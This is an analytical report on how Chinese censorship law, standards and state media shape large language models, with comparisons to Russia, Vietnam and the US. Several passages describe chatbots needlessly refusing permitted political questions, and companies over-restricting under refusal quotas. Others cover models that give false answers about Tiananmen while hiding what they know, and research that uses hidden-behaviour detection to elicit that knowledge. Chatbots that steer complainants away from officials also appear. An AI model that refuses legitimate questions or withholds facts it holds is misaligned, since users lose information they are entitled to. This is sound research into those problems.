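Censors deleted posts for their *collective-action potential*, the degree to which they might help people organise. King and colleagues applied the term to whole events, such as a protest or the arrest of someone who had led protests before. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about three such events, but about 10 per cent of posts about three policy topics, including the one-child policy. These rates were similar whether posts attacked the government or defended it. Censors left up a tirade that called a city government "without humanity" and said its officials all had mistresses, but deleted a post that condemned a man for bombing government buildings over the demolition of his home and praised the compensation the state pays in such cases.

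This method could not detect posts that websites held back before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts. They randomly assigned which accounts would write for or against the government, and about which events. Writing about a collective-action event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, while criticising the government made no measurable difference. The sites' software held 40 per cent of the posts for review, and 63 per cent of those, about a quarter of all the posts, never appeared. The software selected posts poorly, if anything stopping slightly more that supported the government, and it was human censors who distinguished posts about protest from posts that only criticised the government.

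King and colleagues suggest that criticism is useful to the central government because it reveals which local officials are making people angry. Allowing criticism for this reason while suppressing speech that could organise people is *selective tolerance*. King and colleagues infer this motive from what censors deleted, and they say there is no evidence on whether anyone designed the rules. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes a different view from other scholars, that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Censors also reliably deleted criticism of censorship. Neither study could count what people were too afraid to write.

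Even a censorship policy aimed only at crowds deprives the state of some information. One event in the experiment was a protest in Panxu, a village in Fujian province, where villagers said officials had underpaid them for farmland that was to become a golf course. Once thousands had gathered, censors became more likely to remove posts about the dispute, including those that only described it. The local police obviously knew about the protest, but officials elsewhere who relied on social media would have been less likely to hear of it.

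Posts that survived censorship could have helped the Chinese government anticipate strikes. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. A crude alarm that went off whenever anyone in a city used a word connected with strikes would have gone off a day ahead of 115 of the 130 strikes on their list. It would also have gone off on 30 per cent of all days in all cities, so someone would have had to read the posts and dismiss the false alarms. Qin and colleagues estimated that this would take 2,080 hours for three years of posts from the whole country, or about one person's working year. Their list came from the coverage of a foreign broadcaster, Radio Free Asia, and the alarm might have done worse on strikes too small for the broadcaster to cover.

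The posts revealed less about corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption to 480 in similar positions who were not. Two to seven months before the charges, the average charged official appeared in 3.9 posts that mentioned corruption, and the average official in the other group in 0.4. A few notorious cases probably account for much of that difference, because 133 of the 200 had still not appeared in any such post two months before the authorities acted. A government that investigated every official mentioned in at least one would have picked out 67 of the charged officials (34 per cent) and 125 of the others (26 per cent). Some of the others may also have been corrupt, since the authorities decide whom to charge.

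Tolerating these posts is risky for a regime. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that social media substantially increased the spread of protests and strikes from place to place between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship.

### Enough to survive, enough to govern

Regimes that punish candour have often lasted for decades, and Dimitrov set out to explain why. Dictators who can't tell how much opposition they face should repress too much, concede too little and fall often, yet single-party communist regimes outlast every other kind of dictatorship. He concludes that these regimes found ways to learn what they needed, and that information helps a regime last longer when its leaders are able to use it.

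In a comment on Farrell's essay, a reader called LFC argued more radically that such regimes never needed to know very much. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. LFC attributes its survival to its origins in revolution and civil war, which produced a loyal elite and bound the party to the army. LFC adds that the rest of Chinese society is too fragmented to challenge it. If reports from local officials and a few informers were enough for the party in 1960 or 1989, they may be enough now.

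This is a serious objection to the idea that ignorance brings governments down, but a much weaker one to the idea that ignorance makes them worse. China's leaders survived a famine that false reports had helped to cause, while East Germany's fell even though they had informers throughout the country. How long a regime lasts is therefore a poor guide to how much it knows.

Staying in power and governing well also require different knowledge. In 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a chemical plant. City officials noticed, made that weekend working days and required students to attend school. A few hundred people demonstrated, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The Chengdu officials needed to know only the date and place to prevent a large crowd. Deciding whether the plant should go ahead would have required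 them to find out whether it was dangerous and what residents would accept in return for living near it.

Officials also treat preventing unrest as more urgent than correcting an injustice that nobody is protesting. By December 2016, a national campaign against corruption had not implicated any of J. Prefecture's leaders, including those whom citizens had accused online. The accusations may have been false, but the provincial government never received most of them, so it could not find out. None of this threatened its hold on power.

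### What the channels depended on

People have to believe that complaining is worth the trouble before they will do it. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese counties, and about a third replied. Counties were more likely to respond if the writer threatened to act collectively or to tell higher levels of government. A chatbot that sends people to official channels might bring in more complaints if the office replies, but might otherwise teach people to stop asking. A chatbot that won't help with a joint petition also removes some of the pressure that makes officials reply.

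The information must also reach someone it doesn't accuse. Weibo was useful to Beijing partly because national authorities regulated it and local officials couldn't delete what they disliked. The province above J. Prefecture relied on a summary written by a propaganda department that answered to the accused. A model that sorts residents' complaints may be in the same position as that department if the county runs it.

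A complaint is most useful when it is specific. Some of the corruption posts named a village secretary and the fund the money had come from, which an investigator could start from. A model can help someone word such a complaint better without any loss to the state, but if it advises the person to remove the name, or turns the accusation into a general concern about compliance, the investigator has nothing to start from.

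Fear also affects what people are willing to say. Weibo at first let people post anonymously. A 2012 rule required users to identify themselves, but companies had still not fully enforced it three years later. Qin and colleagues found that people who wrote about protests or corruption kept posting about as much as other users, which suggests that punishment was rare. Like a petition, a conversation with a chatbot is hidden from the neighbours, but if the service requires a login, the authorities can find out who is asking, and people who know this may ask less.

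Officials who counted letters could notice when the letters stopped. If a chatbot persuaded a villager not to write, the only record of her grievance would be in its logs.

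## Laws that require models to express official values

Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI makes the company that provides a chatbot responsible for its answers as the producer of the content. Weibo could leave up a complaint about a village secretary because a user had written it, but a chatbot provider can't defend an answer by attributing it to someone else.

### A duty and a ban

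The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Measures in July 2023. They took effect that August and are still in force. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes an English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that begins with prosperity and democracy and ends with integrity and friendship. The same clause forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. The translation in AGORA runs the duty and the ban together, but the law firm Sidley's translation,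 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), clearly separates them.

The draft of April 2023 went further, requiring the content itself to "embody" the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). Taken literally, that rule would have barred a chatbot from giving a recipe for soup. The final text applies the duty to providing and using the service, and a company can arguably meet it by preventing its chatbot from producing content that conflicts with the values.

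The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that use a model only internally, but the 2025 Guidelines tell government offices to choose filed models. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the regulator have it blocked.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that can shape public opinion or has "the capacity for social mobilization". The second criterion resembles the collective-action potential that King and colleagues found censors looking for on social media. In practice, a developer makes two filings, one with the central regulator for its algorithm and one with the provincial regulator for the generative service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

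These rules do give the state some information. Article 14 requires a company that finds illegal content to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the company must act against them, keep the records and report the activity. These reports cover offences, so a company whose chatbot received a thousand questions about unpaid land compensation would have nothing to report unless some of them looked like incitement.

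Article 21 relies mainly on older laws for penalties. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop forbidden information. Where the older laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. No article penalises a company for having a chatbot that answers too little.

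### Keywords and question banks

It is hard to test whether a chatbot upholds a value such as friendship, so developers work from TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subject since November 2025, and CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

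Both documents list 31 risks. Eight count as violating core socialist values and repeat the bans in Article 4 almost word for word. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongs, the rights of other people, and bad answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In testing, a model therefore counts as upholding the values if those eight kinds of content are absent.

The main figures are the same in both documents:

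| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None of its own; used in checking data and answers |
| Questions that probe for the 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks, in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 |
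| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | At most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 |
| Training data | Hand check of 4,000 items; software check of 10% of the data | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

Developers choose most of the keywords on these lists themselves. They must include 200 for each of the eight risks to official values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, a total of 2,500, but they choose the other 7,500. Because the lists are updated weekly, a developer could have added Panxu's name within days of the protest there, had such a list existed. A filter built on the list might then have blocked a question about what the farmland was worth as readily as a call to gather.

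The 90 per cent pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, so the test is more lenient about politics than it looks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 400 on official values. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. The model could give forbidden answers to half of those and still pass if it made no other mistakes. A company that keeps its chatbot away from politics altogether must be worried about something besides this test, such as questions from an official or a screenshot that spreads online.

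The limits on training text are stricter. Before collecting from a source, which can be a whole website, the developer checks a sample. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. If 60,000 of a local forum's million posts were objectionable, the developer could not use the other 940,000 either. The developer checks again after collecting, then filters whatever is left. People use local forums to complain about local officials, and the developer decides whether a complaint about land compensation undermines social stability.

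TC260-003 banned training on any information blocked under China's internet laws. The data chapter of the later national standard has no such clause, so developers may now have somewhat more foreign text to draw on, though they still have to filter it and combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. TC260-003 also required developers to check user input in every conversation so as to guide the model towards "positive" content. The national standard's chapter on models omits this requirement.

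### Why a model can't comply by staying silent

A model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it is supposed to answer. Refusing everything political would be the simplest way to avoid forbidden answers, but it would exceed the second limit, so the developer has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

The second bank must contain at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, image, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so the developer cannot fill it only with questions on uncontroversial subjects. Both documents also state the general rule that the model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite forbidden content, and answer all others.

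If a model refuses to answer a question about how China chooses its leaders, the refusal counts against it. If it answers as a critic would, an assessor may decide that it has harmed the nation's image. Both documents also ask developers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". The remaining options are the official account or a bland description. No rule dictates the wording, but the bans and the duty to answer together come close to requiring the model to give the government's view.

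Yang and colleagues found that refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose from one generation of Qwen to the next. The ceiling could help explain both changes, but their comparison can't show that it caused them, because much else changed between those models.

The ceiling on refusals may make matters worse for an official who relies on the model, because a fluent answer that gives the official account is harder to correct for than a refusal.

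The ceiling is easier to meet than it sounds, because the developer writes the questions and can ask about the political system in ways that invite a textbook answer. Neither document defines a refusal, so a reply that sends someone to official channels might count as an answer. Neither bank has to include the villager's question about her compensation. Under the general rule the model should answer it, but a test of 300 other questions will not show whether it does.

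There is also an exception for specialised models. The developer of a housing assistant, for example, can leave unrelated subjects out of the questions the assistant must answer, but has to add them to the questions it must refuse. The assistant may therefore have to refuse questions about politics that a general chatbot has to answer.

The legal force of these numbers is uncertain. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the figures for refusals, which were requirements in TC260-003, are now in an appendix labelled "for reference". In its introduction to the national standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to meet the figures.

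### How officials check

A developer first assesses itself or hires someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, the report on an in-house assessment must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. These named signatories have more to fear from a scandal than an anonymous engineer does. A developer that does not meet the requirements can still submit the report, with an explanation and a plan to improve.

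Officials also put questions to the models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI*, that the Cyberspace Administration was testing models from large technology companies and start-ups. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said officials came to its office to carry out the audit. The model failed for reasons that weren't very clear, so the company had to consult its peers and guess what to change. The model passed the second time, after months of work. This account comes from one anonymous employee and describes an early stage of the system.

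The filing process seems to have become quicker. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that filing took two months on average and that they were offering companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had filed 216 models by then, more than any other city or province.

The number of filed services nationwide has also risen quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, 446 of them new that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026. By then, local regulators had also registered 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model, so the restrictions in one model can reach the users of many products. Each application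 must display its model's name and filing number.

The regulator also runs campaigns between filings. One that began in April 2025 had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by June, including unfiled services and tools for making fake nude pictures. A larger one began in April 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI law from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that by July officials had acted against more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. They also took down nine open-source datasets. Their targets included missing filings, weak filters, missing labels on AI-made content and "data poisoning", which means planting bad material for models to learn from.

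These totals don't show how much of the work was political. The second phase was to concentrate on rumours, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to children and fake accounts, which also worry many governments that don't censor political criticism. But the campaign changed how companies behave. Huawei's app store added a check for filings, so an unfiled chatbot may now struggle to reach users even if no official notices it.

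China has no general AI law yet, but its planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up drafting one. Separate rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect the same month. According to Merits & Tree, they mostly address emotional dependence, privacy and the protection of children and older people.

### Russia, Vietnam and the United States

Russia's law links official values to privileges. The lower house passed it on 8 July 2026, and President Vladimir Putin signed it later that month. *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Goncharuk, 2026), a report in the government newspaper, describes the two categories of large model that the law creates. A "sovereign" model may contain only Russian components, while a "national" one may use open components from abroad. Both must conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values".

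A developer can decline to seek either status. *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»*, a post by the user praseodim (2026) on a Russian programmers' site, quotes the law at length and lists what the developer then gives up: state support under the law, access to federal data for training, and an exemption that allows training on copyrighted work without permission. Organisations will also have to use models with one of the two statuses in certain settings. The government has yet to issue the full list of settings, but praseodim expects it to include at least state bodies and critical infrastructure. Organisations that already use other models in these settings can keep them until September 2032.

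Nobody knows yet how strict the check on values will be, because the government still has to set the procedure. The State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) stresses that this is a framework law that depends on further rules. The requirements for the two categories apply only from March 2027. An examiner could ask for a few hundred sample answers, as in China, or for little more than a signed declaration.

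Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, is milder on this point. It sorts AI systems by risk and includes respect for Vietnamese ethics and cultural values among its general principles. Its bans cover particular acts, such as spreading faked content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It has no equivalent of China's question banks. But Vietnam's older bans on propaganda against the state still apply online, so a company there has good reason to consider them when training a chatbot.

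In the United States, President Donald Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they should not slant answers towards an ideology. The only ideology the order named was diversity, equity and inclusion, so its neutrality was somewhat one-sided. The order did allow developers to build in a partisan judgement if users asked for it or could readily see it.

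In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents about how their models work. A seller that broke the terms and didn't fix the violation could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Companies could still sell any model to other customers.

The Federal Trade Commission has since drafted a statement that would affect ordinary consumers. Under the July 2026 draft, which Merits & Tree summarise, a company may be deceiving customers if it advertises its model as objective while steering the answers for reasons it doesn't disclose. An American company could avoid the charge by disclosing the slant, whereas disclosure would not make a forbidden answer legal in China.

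| | Who is bound | Is a view compelled? | Who judges | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Anyone offering a service to the mainland public | Mostly bans, but the duty to answer pushes models towards the official view | The developer first, then provincial and central regulators | No filing; fines, suspension or prosecution |
| Russia | Developers that want "sovereign" or "national" status | Models must conform to traditional values; the test is not yet known | The government or a body it names | Loss of state support, data, the copyright exemption and some customers |
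| Vietnam | Developers, providers and users of AI | No; bans on particular acts, with values as a general principle | Government ministries | Fines or prosecution |
| United States | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | No, but the order singles out one ideology as a bias | The agency that buys | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal |

The rules also differ in whose knowledge they put at risk. China's rules cover the public first, and the Guidelines extend them to officials. If Russia's list turns out as praseodim expects, state offices will have to use models that have passed a check on values, while citizens may still be able to use others. The American order affected only officials. A rule like this can do little to keep citizens from learning about one another, but any distortion it causes would be in the answers that the government reads.

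### Do companies restrict more than the state needs?

A common argument about censorship is that vague rules and one-sided penalties make companies stricter than the state needs them to be. The argument holds only if the rules are vague and the penalties are one-sided.

Suppose every question has a sensitivity score from 0 to 100, and officials object to answers to questions that score above 60. A company that knows this limit answers everything up to 60. Now suppose the company only estimates that the limit is 60, and could easily be wrong by 10 points either way (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10). If it loses as much by refusing a permitted question as by answering a forbidden one, it still stops at 60, because the two risks balance.

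If answering a forbidden question hurts the company 19 times as much as refusing a permitted one, the company should answer only when the chance of crossing the line is at most 1 in 20. With an uncertainty of 10 points about where the line is, it stops at about 44 and refuses everything between 44 and 60, although the state would have accepted those answers. If clearer guidance cut the uncertainty to 2 points, the company would stop at about 57. A heavier penalty for needless refusals would also lead it to answer more of these questions.

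Chinese companies do face something like this. Neither standard explains what harms the nation's image, and the company in Hangzhou had to guess why it had failed. A company can lose its service over a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal annoys a user and may lose the company a point on a test whose questions it wrote itself. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities about services that break the Measures, but the Measures impose no general duty to answer questions.

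On the other hand, large companies helped to write the standards, and officials in Beijing now coach applicants, so these rules are probably clearer to companies than to outsiders. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots helpful, because users can switch. And the 2026 campaign found thousands of products to act against, so many companies evidently do less than the rules require. The argument fits large companies best, since they have well-known services to lose, while a small developer with an unfiled app may hope that nobody notices.

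The phrase "more than the state needs" is also too simple, because officials in different parts of the state want different things. An official at the internet regulator will be in trouble if a chatbot insults the leadership, but is unlikely to be blamed if one fails to help a villager describe a corrupt land deal. So the regulator, like the company, risks more by allowing too much than by restricting too much. A company could restrict exactly as much as the regulator wants and still withhold criticism that national leaders would find useful. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture similarly satisfied its own superiors but left the province uninformed.

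The best evidence of over-compliance so far comes from comparing two earlier findings. In the early 2010s, censors let most criticism of the government stay on social media, but the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested often refused to write such criticism, even when it did not organise anyone. If the state still tolerated as much as it did then, many of those refusals would be more cautious than the state required. But the studies are more than a decade apart, and the state may have become less tolerant. The companies also face a greater risk than Weibo did, because Weibo only left users' complaints online, while Article 9 treats a company as the producer of a complaint its model writes.

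## How official values get into a model

Before a Chinese company starts training a model, censors and propaganda officials have already shaped much of the text the model will learn from. The company then filters that text, teaches the model how to answer, and screens users' questions and the model's answers. Each step can keep information from users, but a state that wants to recover some of that information can undo the later steps far more easily than the earlier ones.

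### What the censored web lacks

Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu, had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015 (Yang and Roberts, 2021, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*). Its size makes it attractive to developers who need Chinese text. But it had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or on well-known activists such as Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on another activist, Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error. Reviewers check every edit before it appears, and pages on political figures may cite only government media.

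Censorship in one country can also reduce what people write elsewhere. Yang and Roberts cite a study of an earlier block on Wikipedia, in 2005, after which even contributors who were not blocked wrote less, apparently because they had lost much of their audience.

To see how such gaps affect software, Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. They compared embeddings made by the same method from each encyclopedia, measuring how close words for democracy, freedom and collective action were to words such as "stability" and "chaos". The distances differed significantly between the two encyclopedias. Programs trained on identical news headlines, but with different embeddings, then differed in which headlines about elections or the Communist Party they classified as positive.

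An outsider can look for a similar effect in a chatbot by asking it the same question in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, and in traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. The wording can otherwise be identical. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs. The answer in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while the answer in traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide. The researchers also used a classifier that could tell censored from uncensored text 91 per cent of the time, and found signs of this bias in every model they tested, including ones that China blocks.

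The test can't show whether criticism is absent from the Simplified Chinese text or just outweighed by official text. People in Taiwan may also write differently about China for reasons unrelated to censorship.

### What state media add

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Ahmed and colleagues searched it for 326 sites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325.

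Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much "state-coordinated media" a training set contains and tested how that text affects a model. Their six studies began with two collections of it: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set derived from the Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched.

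The share of matching documents was much higher for politics. It ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, but stayed close to the average among documents about football or the weather. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have kept most of them.

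There were 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but that figure compares copies found anywhere with pages from a single site. When Waight and colleagues also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest almost exactly. Five commercial models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model that can finish a distinctive sentence was probably trained on it, though the sentence may not have affected its other answers.

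The third study tested that influence directly. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text. All three copies then went through the same post-training in English and answered, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer Llama gave without the extra text. If the extra text had no effect, about half the answers would be judged more favourable. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent were.

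All three kinds of text raised the figure, but scripted news raised it most, so the effect doesn't come only from training on more Chinese text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text both answered that it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The experiment concentrated the scripted articles more than ordinary training would. They came one after another, late in training, when text tends to have more influence. At the rate found in CulturaX, 6,400 matches would be spread across about 390,000 Chinese documents. But CulturaX as a whole contains more than 480 times that many matches.

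If state media affect commercial models in the same way, the models should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated so that they couldn't tell which language the question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 per cent when it was not. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged their own answers, the figures for questions about China were 84 and 88 per cent, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. Osmonbekov's report on these two models describes this same research, so it isn't separate evidence.

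Most of the models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism among people who write in Chinese may explain the favourable answers about China, but not those about Russia and North Korea. State media friendly to both governments might explain those.

The fifth study used questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question sites instead of the researchers' own, and the gap remained. Half of the political requests to ChatGPT that Waight and colleagues sampled were for help with writing for school or work, so a slant can also reach other readers through an essay or a report.

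The sixth study compared 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about it tended to be in its own language than in English. The trend did not appear when the questions in those languages were about the United States or China.

These audits date from 2023 to early 2025. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase, language and country tests with models current in 2026. The newer models completed many more of the state-media phrases, as expected of larger models. All still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and across 38 countries the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

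Only the Llama experiment changed a model's training data. The first two studies show that training data contains, or probably contains, state text. The fourth and fifth show how answers change with the language of the question, but the link to state media is an inference. The comparison of countries is correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Together the studies are good evidence that state media influence models that no Chinese regulator controls, but they don't show how large the effect is in any commercial model.

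### What developers filter out

Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web because much of it is spam or broken. Chinese developers have also filtered text by sensitive words since before the rules on generative AI. *PanGu-α* (2021) describes removing any document that contained more than three words from a list of 724. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes a list of 9,759 words in two classes. Its developers removed the whole article if it contained a "black" word, but only the paragraph containing the word if it was "blue".

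Such a rule affects detailed accounts more than passing mentions, because a long description of a protest is more likely to include a fourth listed word. It also applies regardless of the writer's opinion. An official denunciation of a banned movement contains many of the same words as a defence of it, so a strict filter can leave a model with little knowledge of either side.

The length of a keyword list doesn't show how many of its words are political. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), which describes a large public collection of Chinese training text, gives drugs, violence and racial discrimination as examples of what its list should catch, and justifies the list on grounds of "national security and social ethics". Developers in other countries filter for some of the same things. The current Chinese standard is more revealing because its quotas require part of every keyword list to cover official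 values.

If a developer publishes both its list and its training text, outsiders can apply the list to a fresh sample of web pages and see what it removes. If the training text is unpublished, they could reverse the phrase test and check whether a model can finish well-known sentences that a filter would probably have removed. A failure would be weak evidence of filtering, because models can't finish most sentences they have seen. The evidence would be stronger if the model finished equally common harmless sentences far more often. Researchers would need to run this test before post-training, which might teach the model not to finish the banned sentences.

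### What post-training rewards

Suppose a developer shows its raters two replies to the villager who asked about her missing compensation. One explains how to find the county's payment records, and the other tells her to trust official channels. If the raters consistently prefer the second, training makes the model more likely to give replies like it.

A standard form of this training tries to earn more reward while staying close to the model's earlier behaviour. At its theoretical optimum,

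odds after training = odds before training × *e*^(*d*/*β*),

where *d* is how much more reward one reply earns than the other, and *β* is how strongly the training resists change. Suppose the model would at first have given the candid reply 60 per cent of the time and the official one 40 per cent. If *d*/*β* is 4, the official reply rises to about 97 per cent. The candid reply is now rare, but the model can still produce it, and training has had no particular reason to erase the facts behind it.

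Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered the same questions correctly.

The best way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare a model's versions from before and after it, which is possible only if the developer releases both. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a variation on this method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a reference model to copy Qwen2.5's internal activity on ordinary questions, then looked for questions on which the two still differed. Questions on subjects sensitive in China stood out, but they did not in a similar comparison of Llama 2 models. The signal was modest, and Haselhorst and colleagues stress that it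 can't show whether anyone intended the difference.

Comparing companies gives rougher evidence. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions, which is consistent with the gap Pan and Xu found between Chinese and other developers. Since both Chinese and American developers train on state media, something else must explain part of the difference. Post-training is the obvious explanation, but Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese text.

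### What filters block at the moment of use

A filter can stop an answer that the model has already begun. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was summarising research on censorship in DeepSeek. Partway through, the text broke off into a stock refusal in Chinese that proposed a change of subject, followed by "An unknown error occurred". The model had evidently been able to write about the subject until then. From outside, though, a filter is hard to distinguish from a model that has learned to produce the same refusal, and the error message could have had a technical cause.

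Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, and ask it the same questions they ask the company's service. A restriction that appears only in the service is part of the service rather than the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's restrictions remained in the downloaded copy and also appeared in models trained on its answers.

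### Missing or withheld?

A model may not tell a user about an event because it never learned of it (*missing knowledge*) or because it learned of it but was trained not to mention it (*withheld knowledge*). Censors' deletions and developers' word filters mostly cause missing knowledge, while post-training and filters in the service mostly cause withheld knowledge. State media make the official account the more likely answer even if the model has also learned another, and they need not remove anything to do so.

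A single correct answer shows that a model has learned a fact, as long as the answer is too specific to be a guess. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese.

A model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. If a model reveals a fact it holds on 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that it never does so in *n* attempts is 0.95^*n*. That chance is 60 per cent after 10 attempts and doesn't fall below 5 per cent until the 59th.

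Researchers have looked inside models for where the restrictions sit, but the results can easily mislead. Frank tested nine open-weight models with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The classifiers perfectly separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, but they also perfectly separated food from technology. They even fitted labels that Frank had shuffled at random, because they had thousands of numbers to work with and only 48 political and control questions to sort.

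In a harder test, the classifiers were trained on five sensitive subjects and tested on a sixth. At the best point in each of eight models, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time. One of the eight was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so an internal representation of political sensitivity is not by itself a sign of censorship. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B also had one, but refused none of the political questions in English. Models differ in how they have learned to respond when they detect a sensitive question.

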